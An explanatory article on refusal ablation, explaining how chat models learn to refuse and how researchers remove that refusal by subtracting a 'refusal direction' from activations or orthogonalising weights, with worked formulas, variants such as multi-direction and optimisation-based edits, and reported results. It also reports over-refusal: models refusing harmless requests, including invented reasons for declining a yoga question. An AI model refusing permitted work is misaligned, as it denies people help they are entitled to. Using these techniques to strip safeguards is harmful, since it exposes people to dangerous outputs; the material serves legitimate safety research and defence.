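# Refusal Ablation in Language Models

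## How a language model learns to refuse

Refusal ablation is a family of edits that make a large language model decline fewer requests. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train on a vast amount of text to predict how the text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and all of them decline some requests. Researchers took the word "ablation" from surgery, where it means cutting tissue away. Refusal ablation changes the model's numbers to remove part of what makes it refuse, and leaves the wording of the request alone.

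### One request on its way through a model

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, compare the questions "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" A chat model should decline the first and answer the second. Before either question reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's message ends and where the assistant's answer should begin. The software then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

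The model turns each token into a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. At this point the list for "blow" is the same whatever words stand around it. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (often "MLP") works on one token's list at a time. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that for layer $l$

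$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}.$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If an early layer detects that a request is dangerous, that information can affect the answer only through the residual stream.

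A token's list of numbers can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The two questions therefore produce the same numbers through "How do I blow up a" and differ from the last word onward. From that point, attention can combine "blow up" with "house" or with "balloon", and the difference carries into the template tokens after the question.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

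$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)),$$

where $h_L$ is the list after the last layer, LN rescales it to a standard size, and $W_U$ is the table of numbers that does the scoring. The software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

At this level, a refusal is just a sequence of likely tokens. After the question about the house, the model assigns much of the probability to openings such as "I'm sorry", and once it has produced one, it usually continues with the rest of a refusal. Some models vary their refusals very little. In a sample from OpenAI's GPT-4o, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counts 144 refusals that give no reason, 72% of which are word for word identical. Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons.

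### Weights and activations

The calculation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model computes and stay the same from one request to the next. $W_U$ is a block of weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input, such as the lists in the residual stream. They differ for the house and the balloon, and they do not persist after the answer is finished. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a model's sensitivity to a property of the input becomes visible in its activations, but its weights dispose it to react that way.

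Someone who wants to alter a behaviour can therefore change the activations each time the model runs, or change the weights once and save the result. Both methods require direct access to the model's activations or weights, which a company doesn't give if it offers its model only through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo. Outside researchers study refusal mostly on these models.

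### Directions in activation space

If an activation had only two numbers, it would mark a point on a sheet of paper. The point (4, 3) would lie four steps to the right of the centre and three steps up. A direction is an arrow from the centre, such as one that climbs four steps for every three it goes to the right. To project the point onto this direction, we draw a line from the point that meets the arrow at a right angle, and measure how far from the centre they meet. For (4, 3) the distance is 4.8 steps. The point (4, −3) has a projection of zero because it lies at a right angle to the arrow, as seen from the centre. A point has a negative projection if it lands on the opposite side of the centre from the arrow.

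Scaling the arrow to a length of one gives (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying these numbers by the matching numbers in (4, 3) and adding the results gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The same calculation works on lists of several thousand numbers, which nobody can draw. "Activation space" is the set of all points such a list could mark.

Some directions in a model's activation space appear to correspond to concepts. Beckmann and Queloz use "furriness" as an illustration. Activations from texts about cats would have a large projection onto the furriness direction, while those from texts about tax law would not. The idea that a model encodes concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites among its evidence a "truth direction" that let a simple classifier separate true statements from false ones across many topics.

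A direction can correlate with a concept without the model using it, so researchers test it by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known case, in which Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of test to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

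This picture has two limits. First, a model seems to represent many more concepts than there are numbers in each of its lists. It can do this only if the directions overlap slightly, so changing the numbers along one direction may affect other concepts. Second, some concepts do not fit on a line. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a review, reports that researchers have found weekdays and months arranged in circles. It also concludes that there is no accepted theory of how meaning is organised in these spaces.

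### From text predictor to assistant

The long first phase of training, on text from the web and elsewhere, produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given the question about the house, it might add three more questions or a reply in the style of an internet forum, because documents containing such a question often continue that way. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, which produces most of its tendency to refuse.

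Post-training usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, adjusting the weights so that each answer becomes a little more probable after its request. If the answer to a request for a bomb recipe is an apology, apologies become more probable after similar requests, including ones that weren't in the training data. In preference optimisation, the model is given two answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The combination varies between developers. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which collects the developers' own accounts, Llama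 3.1 went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation and OLMo 2 went through all three, while Mistral AI does not describe how it post-trained Ministral-8B.

Safety is a small part of this training. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists every source of training prompts for an open-weight reasoning model, which few developers do. In the 7-billion-weight version, prompts from safety collections make up about 90,000 of 2.27 million supervised examples, or 4%, and about 6% of the 200,000 preference pairs. Not all of these prompts call for a refusal. The answers to the safety prompts in the supervised stage came from another company's model, DeepSeek R1. On the developers' own safety tests, the model scored 65.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 67.7 after preference training and 70.7 after reinforcement learning, so the two later stages added only 4.9 points.

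A language model can learn to refuse from a few hundred examples of refusal. Kim and Kim took base models with no earlier instruction training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and Mistral-7B with 1%.

Refusal training changes the same weights that hold a model's grammar and arithmetic, rather than adding a separate refusal unit, so one kind of training can disturb the results of another. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave the finished chat version of Llama-3.1-8B further supervised training on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions. Its rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts in up to 60 languages fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, but its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, also fell, from 84.0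 to 67.9. The refusals may not have caused that drop, since the researchers suspect the quality of the general instructions. In the other direction, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* reports that fine-tuning on harmless material weakens refusal, even though a simple classifier can still tell from the model's activations whether a request was harmful.

The training method matters as well as the choice of examples. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse using three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation. The reasoning examples produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models. "Learned refusal", a model's own trained tendency to decline a request in its answer, therefore describes a behaviour that two models may produce in different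 ways.

A product can also stop a request with an external filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers. Editing the model's weights does not affect this filter.

### Over-refusal

Kim and Kim's newly trained models also refused harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B, which refused nearly everything in AdvBench, fully answered only 39% of the questions in XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. For example, it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, or false refusal. It follows from training, where "blow up" and "shoot" often appear in requests that are refused, so the model learns to associate refusal with those words as well as with harm.

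The stock apology seems to make models refuse more harmless requests. When Kim and Kim cut it from the training answers and kept only the explanation of why the request was a bad idea, Llama's compliance on the harmless set rose from 39% to 71%, and it answered the balloon question. When the explanation also named the particular act the user had asked about, compliance reached 80%. That version also slightly raised compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench, from 2% to 4%.

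Current models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues tested leading open models on pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, built from the same sentence frame. On the pairs derived from HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B both gave unsafe answers to well under 1% of the harmful prompts, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the harmless ones and Qwen refused 3.5%. On a second, more adversarial set, they refused 45.1% and 17.0% of the harmless prompts. Extra training can also change a model's refusal rate. Supervised fine-tuning raised Olmo-3-7B's rate on the harmless HarmBench-derived prompts from 2.7% to 28.4%, and preference optimisation afterwards lowered it only to 19.8%.

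These percentages are probably too high. Human experts who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, and when they disagreed, it was often because the softened prompt still seemed harmful to them. Separating false refusals from justified ones also requires a value judgment. *Blind Refusal* (2026) adds a class of requests that standard tests leave out, in which someone wants help getting around an unjust or absurd rule. Whether refusing such a request is an error depends on what one thinks of the rule.

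OpenAI has moved away from training its models to a strict choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show why with a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The company's model o3 answered it in full when it looked like an engineering exercise, and refused when the wording sounded a little more sinister, though both versions asked for the same information. For GPT-5 the researchers changed the reward in reinforcement learning to

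$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ grades the safety of the answer from 0 to 1 and $h$ its helpfulness. A plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare apology earns little, because it does not help. What pays, when a full answer would be unsafe, is to withhold the dangerous details and help with the rest. In a controlled comparison with a refusal-trained twin, a model trained this way was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and about as safe on openly malicious ones. It also makes refusals harder to count, since a single answer may now decline one half of a request and carry out the other.

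## Which techniques count as refusal ablation

Writers disagree about what to call the removal of a model's refusals and how much the name covers. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* (2026) that abliteration is "the removal of a model's capacity to refuse", and adds that there is no single method of doing it. Truong, in *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, uses the word for one particular calculation on a model's weights. Isaac David and Arthur Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, observe that practitioners use the word inconsistently. Some mean a change to a running model, some a change to its saved weights, and some the "uncensored" models that people then publish.

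Most of the research fits a definition with three tests. A technique counts as refusal ablation if

- it changes the model's weights or activations, and leaves the prompt alone;
- it finds its target by contrasting requests the model refuses with requests it answers; and
- it removes or redirects that target without training the model on sample answers.

Refusal ablation requires a change inside the model, so it excludes jailbreak prompts, such as a harmful request presented as a scene in a novel. David and Gervais likewise distinguish jailbreaks, which change the input, from ablation, which changes the model or the activations it computes. The distinction matters in practice because outsiders cannot edit closed models, yet *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that many jailbreak prompts work on them.

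Researchers tie the edit to refusal by running the model on two sets of requests and comparing its activations. They usually sort the requests by harmfulness and assume the model will refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. Because models don't always do this, Dombrowski and colleagues also check whether the model's most likely first token begins a refusal, and filter their prompts accordingly. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an experiment by Petrov in which harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones yielded no working refusal direction. The usual comparison may therefore partly pick up differences in topic.

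The rule about sample answers separates ablation from fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues note that their weight edit uses neither examples of harmful answers nor gradient-based optimisation, the procedure behind ordinary training, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect an error score and then adjusts all the weights to lower that score. An edit that avoids one usually avoids the other, but some newer edits use optimisation without sample answers. The rule covers only sample answers, including any that the model writes for itself during reinforcement learning. The newer edits satisfy it, although whether they should be called ablation is debatable.

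### From surgery to "abliteration"

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the term "ablation" from surgery in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had built every component of a speech recognition system but didn't know how much each one contributed, so he proposed removing components one at a time and measuring what got worse. Researchers later did the same to artificial neural networks, modeling the method on ablative brain surgery. The method works only if the system degrades gracefully, because if removing any component makes the whole system fail, researchers can't tell what that component contributed.

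Arditi and colleagues first use "directional ablation" in Newell's sense, erasing a direction from a model's activations to investigate its role. Later in the paper they make the change permanent and present it as a jailbreak, so the loss of refusals becomes the goal as well as evidence of the direction's role. Most people who have since used the technique wanted the edited model itself.

The word "abliterated" came from a developer who publishes edited models under the name FailSpy. In the notes to *Phi-3-vision-128k-instruct-abliterated-alpha*, an edited version of a Microsoft model, he calls it "a fun play-on-words" that combines "ablate" and "obliterated". He says he coined it to distinguish his models from "uncensored" ones, which other people had made by fine-tuning. Despite the name, he warns that the model may still refuse a request, misunderstand it or lecture the user about ethics.

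The notes are undated, but the word "abliteration" was in use by 13 June 2024, when Maxime Labonne published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), a tutorial that brought it to a wider audience. Labonne credits FailSpy's code, which builds on code by Arditi and colleagues. He uses the word both for changes made while the model runs and for changes saved in its weights. Since then, people have mostly used it for changes saved in the weights.

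Neither FailSpy nor Labonne limited the word "abliteration" to refusal. FailSpy describes an inverse operation, "augmentation", that would strengthen a behaviour. Labonne mentions a FailSpy model with a melancholy way of talking and calls the technique "fine-tuning without retraining". The melancholy model uses the same algebra as refusal ablation, but it fails the contrast test because giving a model a gloomy style requires comparing styles, not refused and answered requests.

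Another difficulty with the name is that a published model labelled "abliterated" may have been trained further after the ablation. Ablating Labonne's demonstration model removed its refusals but lowered its scores on every benchmark he tried, so he then trained it with preference optimisation, which recovered most of the loss. The finished model still had "abliterated" in its name.

### Members, borderline cases and non-members

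| Technique | Changes weights or activations? | Finds its target by contrasting requests? | Avoids training on sample answers? | Refusal ablation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation at run time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight orthogonalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of several directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation addition, used against refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borderline: it shifts activations and erases nothing |
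| Pruning of safety-related weights | Yes | Partly: it compares how much weights matter | Yes | Borderline |
| Low-rank edits fitted by optimisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it fits weights to a numerical goal | Borderline |
| Jailbreak prompts | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on compliant answers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Base models | No edit | No edit | No edit | No |
| Models trained only to be helpful | Yes | No | No | No |
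| Switching off an external filter | No | No | Yes | No |

#### One direction

Directional ablation at run time subtracts each activation's component along a single direction in activation space, on the assumption that this direction carries refusal and that removing it stops the model from refusing. Weight orthogonalisation rests on the same assumption but builds the subtraction into the weights. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent. David and Gervais see one advantage in the run-time version, which is that a laboratory can test a model without its refusals and without creating a modified model file that others could copy.

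Later variants often keep the single direction and start from a different idea of why removing it does damage. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* describes several:

- Projected abliteration assumes that the difference in means contains, along with refusal, something the model needs for ordinary requests.
- Magnitude-preserving abliteration adds the assumption that harm comes from changing the size of a model's activations as well as their direction.
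- Affine editing assumes that "no refusal" corresponds to some value other than zero along the direction, so that zeroing it overshoots or undershoots.
- Null-space methods assume that ordinary requests leave some directions unused and that refusal lies among them. If harmful and harmless requests share their directions, protecting the harmless ones also blocks the edit.

Jacobian-space ablation is another variant that uses a single direction, but it looks for that direction elsewhere. It is based on the assumption that the refusal signal that matters is the part later layers use, and that averaging over the residual stream mixes this part with other things. It changes the model's other behaviour very little, but by its developers' own measurements it also removes little refusal.

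#### Several directions

Gülmez (2025), in *Gabliteration*, removes several directions at once. He assumes that refusal is spread over several related directions and that a difference in means captures only the strongest, so the others can still trigger refusal on their own. Piras and colleagues, whose work Young reviews, start from the idea that requests about weapons and requests about self-harm may trigger refusal along different directions, and that one average over all requests may represent none of them well. They proved that the ordinary difference in means is a special case of their method, so the single-direction and multi-direction techniques are more closely related than their names suggest.

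One method uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. It shifts the whole distribution of activations for harmful requests onto the one for harmless requests, instead of picking out separate directions. The method is based on the assumption that refusal depends on how the activations for harmful requests are distributed as a whole. It is the clearest example of redirecting a target instead of removing it.

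Removing each additional direction takes away some of the model's capacity to represent other things. Researchers disagree about whether refusal occupies several directions, but the definition of refusal ablation doesn't depend on this, because all these methods start from the same kind of contrast and none of them needs a sample answer.

Whether these techniques count as abliteration has depended on the writer and the date. Gülmez presents his method as an advance beyond "traditional abliteration". In the same month, Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) linked the word to directional orthogonalisation. Eleven months later, Young's review listed Gülmez's method as a kind of abliteration.

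#### Activation addition

Activation addition uses the same difference in means as directional ablation, and subtracting that vector to weaken refusal passes all three tests. It is a borderline case because it shifts every activation by a fixed amount instead of removing the component along the direction. In the earlier example, the points (4, 3) and (4, −3) had projections of 4.8 and zero along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablation subtracts each point's own projection, so both end at zero. Subtracting a fixed five steps moves the first point to −0.2 and the second to −5. A request that had nothing to do with refusal is therefore shifted as much as one the model was about to decline.

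Authors differ on which techniques count as refusal ablation. Dombrowski and colleagues use the term only for the edit to the weights and class every change to activations as steering, though they cite Arditi and colleagues under both headings. David and Gervais group projection, counter-steering and mixtures of projection and addition together as inference-time interventions. Because such mixtures exist, there is good reason not to insist on a sharp border between projection and addition. Adding the vector to make a model refuse more, as Arditi and colleagues also did, uses the same technique but would not count as refusal ablation.

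#### Pruning

Pruning sets selected weights to zero. Using it to remove refusals assumes that safety depends on particular weights, and that these can be separated from the weights that make a model generally useful. Young cites a 2024 study by Wei, Huang and colleagues that found about 3% of weights to be safety-critical. Pruning is ablation in Newell's original sense, perhaps more so than anything else in the table, because it removes parts of the network. It meets the contrast test only loosely, because it compares how much a weight matters for safe behaviour with how much it matters for other tasks, whereas the standard methods compare the activations that two sets of requests produce.

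### Edits that use optimisation

The hardest techniques to classify are a group of recent edits that fit their changes by numerical optimisation. The main example is Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA). Its developer makes no assumption about the shape of refusal. ARA works on one weight matrix at a time and looks for a low-rank change, a small adjustment built from two thin matrices. The change is meant to preserve the matrix's outputs for harmless requests, and to move its outputs for harmful requests closer to the harmless ones and away from what they were before. In principle, it can remove any form of refusal carried by the matrix's outputs, whether refusal lies along one direction, along several or in some curved pattern.

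Young's 2026 study calls abliteration "a fine-tuning-free weight edit" and counts ARA as a variant of it. That description fits poorly with ARA, which adjusts weights step by step to lower an error score over a set of examples. Most people in the field would call that training. ARA also produces a low-rank adapter, which many people use for fine-tuning. Young mentions that ARA may overfit, meaning that it may work better on the requests used to fit it than on new ones, which is a typical weakness of trained models. He leaves fine-tuning out of his comparison because it needs gradient updates, but the numerical method that fits ARA's changes also follows gradients.

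There are still good reasons to call ARA ablation. It uses no sample answers to show what compliance looks like. It starts from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, as every clear case of ablation does. It also solves for each matrix separately, while fine-tuning passes an error signal back from the model's answer through all its layers. Young's more careful wording, that abliteration needs no "end-to-end gradient training", depends on this last difference. The low-rank format doesn't count for or against calling ARA ablation, because Young also stored the edits of ordinary direction-based methods as adapters while testing them.

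Refusal cones, a method that Young attributes to Wollschläger and colleagues, raise the same difficulty in reverse. They used gradient descent to search for directions whose removal stops refusal and whose addition causes it, while the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. They then removed a direction by plain ablation. ARA instead finds its target with a simple contrast and uses optimisation to remove it. A rule that banned all optimisation would exclude both methods, even though the cone method's removal step is an ordinary projection. A rule about sample answers keeps ARA in and gives a clearer reason for leaving fine-tuning out.

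No one seems to have objected to the name in print. The developer of ARA, whom Young quotes, contrasts it with "standard abliteration" and "traditional directional ablation", which suggests that he sees it as a new kind of abliteration. Still, whether ARA counts as abliteration may change the answer to whether a particular newer model resists abliteration. Young edited older and newer releases from several model families and measured how much refusal remained in each. After direction-based edits, the newer release of a pair kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. After ARA, the range was from 26 points less to 34 more, based on only one ARA run per model. ARA lost less of its effect on the newer model than the direction-based edits did in Gemma and OLMo, but more in Qwen.

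### What falls outside

Jailbreak prompts do not count as refusal ablation because they leave the model unchanged. Arditi and colleagues use "jailbreak" more broadly when they call weight orthogonalisation a "white-box jailbreak", where "white-box" means that the attacker can see inside the model. Some jailbreak prompts also require access to the weights, because their designers use the model's gradients to search for an effective string of characters. The search still produces a prompt, which a user types in without changing the model.

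Fine-tuning on compliant answers changes the same weights as ablation and can have a similar effect on refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues trained models to imitate compliant answers to 51 harmful requests. Such training assumes nothing about where refusal lies in the model or what form it takes. The optimiser finds which weights to change to make compliance more probable, so the training may teach the model new things as well as remove refusal. Fine-tuning also requires different access. Customers can fine-tune a model with private weights if a company sells that as a service, but they cannot ablate it without access to its activations or weights. Hadley reports that ten examples and a few dollars' worth of paid fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model whose developer had kept its weights private.

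A base model has no learned refusal to remove. David and Gervais sensibly include base models in their testing plan as a comparison, since a base model gives some idea of what the network could do before safety training. Helpful-only models have no learned refusal to remove either, because developers train them on sample answers to follow instructions without teaching them to decline any. In conversation, they might be hard to tell apart from an abliterated model, but an abliterated model went through refusal training first and may keep traces of it in how it represents requests.

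Switching off an external filter does not remove the model's own refusals. David and Gervais note that such a filter can block or rewrite an answer without changing anything the model computes.

Dombrowski and colleagues sort developers' protections into four groups: keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, training it to refuse, controlling it from outside with filters and similar tools, and restricting who may use it. Refusal ablation removes only the trained refusals. If a developer removed documents about biological weapons from the training data, deleting a refusal direction would not restore that knowledge. Fine-tuning can restore at least some knowledge that developers have tried to make a model unlearn, which is another reason to distinguish it from refusal ablation.

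### Wide and narrow uses

The narrowest definitions come from people who build defences or compare attacks. Truong defines abliteration as projecting weight matrices to be orthogonal to an extracted refusal direction. His defence makes that direction harder to extract, so it counts as a defence against abliteration under his definition. However, ARA never estimates a direction, so the same defence might do little against it. Young raises this concern about all such defences, which may lose their value if removal stops relying on a direction. A developer's claim that a model resists abliteration therefore means little unless they name the edits they tried.

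Dombrowski and colleagues have a different reason for a narrow definition. They want to know how much more dangerous a model is without its safeguards, so they remove them by fine-tuning and by refusal ablation. They need separate terms for the two methods to compare them clearly.

David and Gervais define ablation more broadly. They use "ablating safety" to mean any controlled change to a model that weakens its refusals, followed by a check on what else has changed. This includes low-rank adapters trained on sample answers but not prompts, which they treat as changes to the input. The broad definition suits their question, which is whether a model can refuse less on legitimate computer-security work without becoming more willing to help with misuse. Applying their conclusions about "ablation" to other work would be risky without checking which technique they refer to, since projection and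 fine-tuning produced quite different balances of usefulness and harm in their tests.

Hadley's definition is the widest, because it depends only on the outcome. He recommends that developers test a model's resistance to abliteration before they release its weights. Under his definition, that test would have to include fine-tuning, which he calls the cheapest route, whereas a developer using Truong's definition could skip fine-tuning and still claim to have done the test. The wide definition makes more sense for a safety rule, since someone who wants a model without refusals will use whichever method works. It is less useful for explaining how a method works. For example, Hadley describes weight surgery as needing "no training data at all", but according to Young it needs a few hundred contrasting requests, though no sample answers.

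Hadley's own figures illustrate how a wide definition can leave the technique unspecified. Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models requests for help with terrorism, and two models whose safety training third parties had removed complied with 89% and 100% of them. Hadley describes these two as community builds of open-weight models, which would fit a fine-tuned model as well as an orthogonalised one. The percentages therefore measure how often models without safeguards comply, and can't be used to score a particular technique.

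## Intervention experiments on a single refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues first searched for a "refusal circuit", meaning the particular neurons and attention heads that work together to produce a refusal. They found its rough outline but learned little from it, as they recount in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post that previewed their 2024 paper. They then asked a coarser question, whether many different harmful requests all produce one shared signal in the residual stream, which then triggers the refusal. If so, erasing the signal should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

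Much of the method Arditi and colleagues used already existed. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) had introduced activation addition, in which researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add the scaled difference at one layer during later runs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged the difference over many pairs of prompts instead of using one. These vectors shifted a model's multiple-choice answers about refusal but did not stop it from refusing in ordinary written replies. Another group had added a "harmfulness" direction to the chat model Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues therefore thought it unsurprising that adding a direction could induce refusal. Their contribution was to remove refusals in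 free-form answers, using the same method on 13 models that newer releases have since superseded.

### The difference in means

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, because by then the model has processed the whole request and has not yet begun its answer. For a given layer and token, they averaged the harmful activations and the harmless activations and subtracted:

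$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each request, such as burglary in one and phishing in another, and keeps what the requests have in common. Dividing the difference $d$ by its length gives the unit vector $r$, which keeps only the direction of $d$.

Suppose each activation had just two numbers, and the average activation was (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). This is the arrow used earlier to explain projection.

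A real model yields one such vector for every combination of layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by testing each on a separate set of requests. They wanted a vector that raised refusal when added, and that lowered refusal when removed while barely changing the model's responses to harmless requests. They also excluded candidates from the last part of the network, where activations are close to the output words. Removing a direction there might only stop the model from writing "I" or "As", the usual first words of a refusal, which would not show what makes it refuse.

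### Removing the direction and adding it

For an activation $x$, directional ablation is the calculation

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x).$$

If $r$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ = (2, 1), the projection of $x$ onto $r$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the component of $x$ along $r$ is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from $x$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto $r$ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

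The harmful average (4, 5) has a projection of 6.4 onto $r$, and the harmless average (1, 1) has a projection of 1.4. Ablation moves both to the same point, (0.16, −0.12), because they differed only along $r$. Individual requests still differ in every other direction, so the model can still answer them. Ablation moves the harmless average much less than the harmful one, but it still changes how the model processes ordinary requests.

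The researchers applied the subtraction at every layer and every token. If they had applied it once, a later layer could have written the component back into the stream.

For activation addition they used the whole difference, length included:

$$x' = x + d.$$

Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average (1, 1) turns it into the harmful average (4, 5), and (2, 1) becomes (5, 5). The vector was added at only one layer, since the residual stream carries the addition to later layers.

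### Why a change to the weights does the same thing

Each part of a layer finishes its work by multiplying some list of numbers $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adding the result, $Wz$, to the residual stream. Directional ablation would then remove the component of $Wz$ along $r$. But the order of the multiplications makes no difference:

$$Wz - r\,r^{\top}(Wz) = (W - r\,r^{\top}W)\,z = W'z.$$

Here $r^{\top}$ is $r$ written as a row, so $r^{\top}(Wz)$ is the projection $r \cdot Wz$. The matrix $W'$ depends only on $r$ and $W$, not on the request, so someone can compute it once, store it in place of $W$, and run the model normally.

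For example, in the toy case, let $W$ have the columns (1, 1) and (1, 0), and let $z$ = (1, 1), so that $Wz$ is the sum of the columns, (2, 1). Ablating that output gives (0.8, −0.6), as before. Ablating the columns instead turns (1, 1) into (0.16, −0.12) and (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which also add up to (0.8, −0.6).

Orthogonalising one matrix is not enough, because the residual stream is a sum of many contributions. Arditi and colleagues orthogonalised every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix, which produces each token's initial vector. The stream then starts with no component along $r$ and nothing later adds one, so the component stays at zero, as it does when $r$ is ablated at every layer. The change to each matrix, $-r\,(r^{\top}W)$, is a rank-one edit, the product of one column and one row.

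*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies both versions to later models that write out their reasoning, including GPT-OSS-20B, and treats the two versions as interchangeable. The proof assumes that $Wz$ enters the residual stream unaltered, but Young points out that some newer models rescale it first, which reintroduces part of the direction.

### Results on 13 chat models

The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some were trained to refuse through preference optimisation and others through fine-tuning alone, so a shared result would be hard to attribute to one developer's training method.

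For the removal test, the researchers gave every model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories from fraud to physical harm. They had not used any of these requests to compute or select the direction. They gave each answer a refusal score, based on whether it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and a safety score, based on whether Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, classified it as safe.

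The refusal and safety scores can disagree. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one edited model did not refuse, but it suggested mixing baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb. Llama Guard rated the answer safe. The edited Qwen 72B showed the reverse disagreement on a request about breaking into a laboratory, opening with a stock refusal and then sketching a plan.

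Without the edit, the models refused nearly every request in JailbreakBench. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers in all of them. In Llama-3 8B, for example, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share rated safe from 97% to 15%. Some answers without a refusal phrase were therefore still rated safe.

The addition test used 100 instructions drawn at random from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. The models normally carried these out, but with the vector added, they refused many of them and gave made-up reasons. Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list present continuous verbs, on the ground that this would be illegal and unethical.

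### Why removal and addition together support a causal claim

Harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways inside a model, and finding a difference doesn't show that the model uses it to refuse. Researchers often look for such differences with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, explains that even an accurate probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and that later layers may not use what the probe detects.

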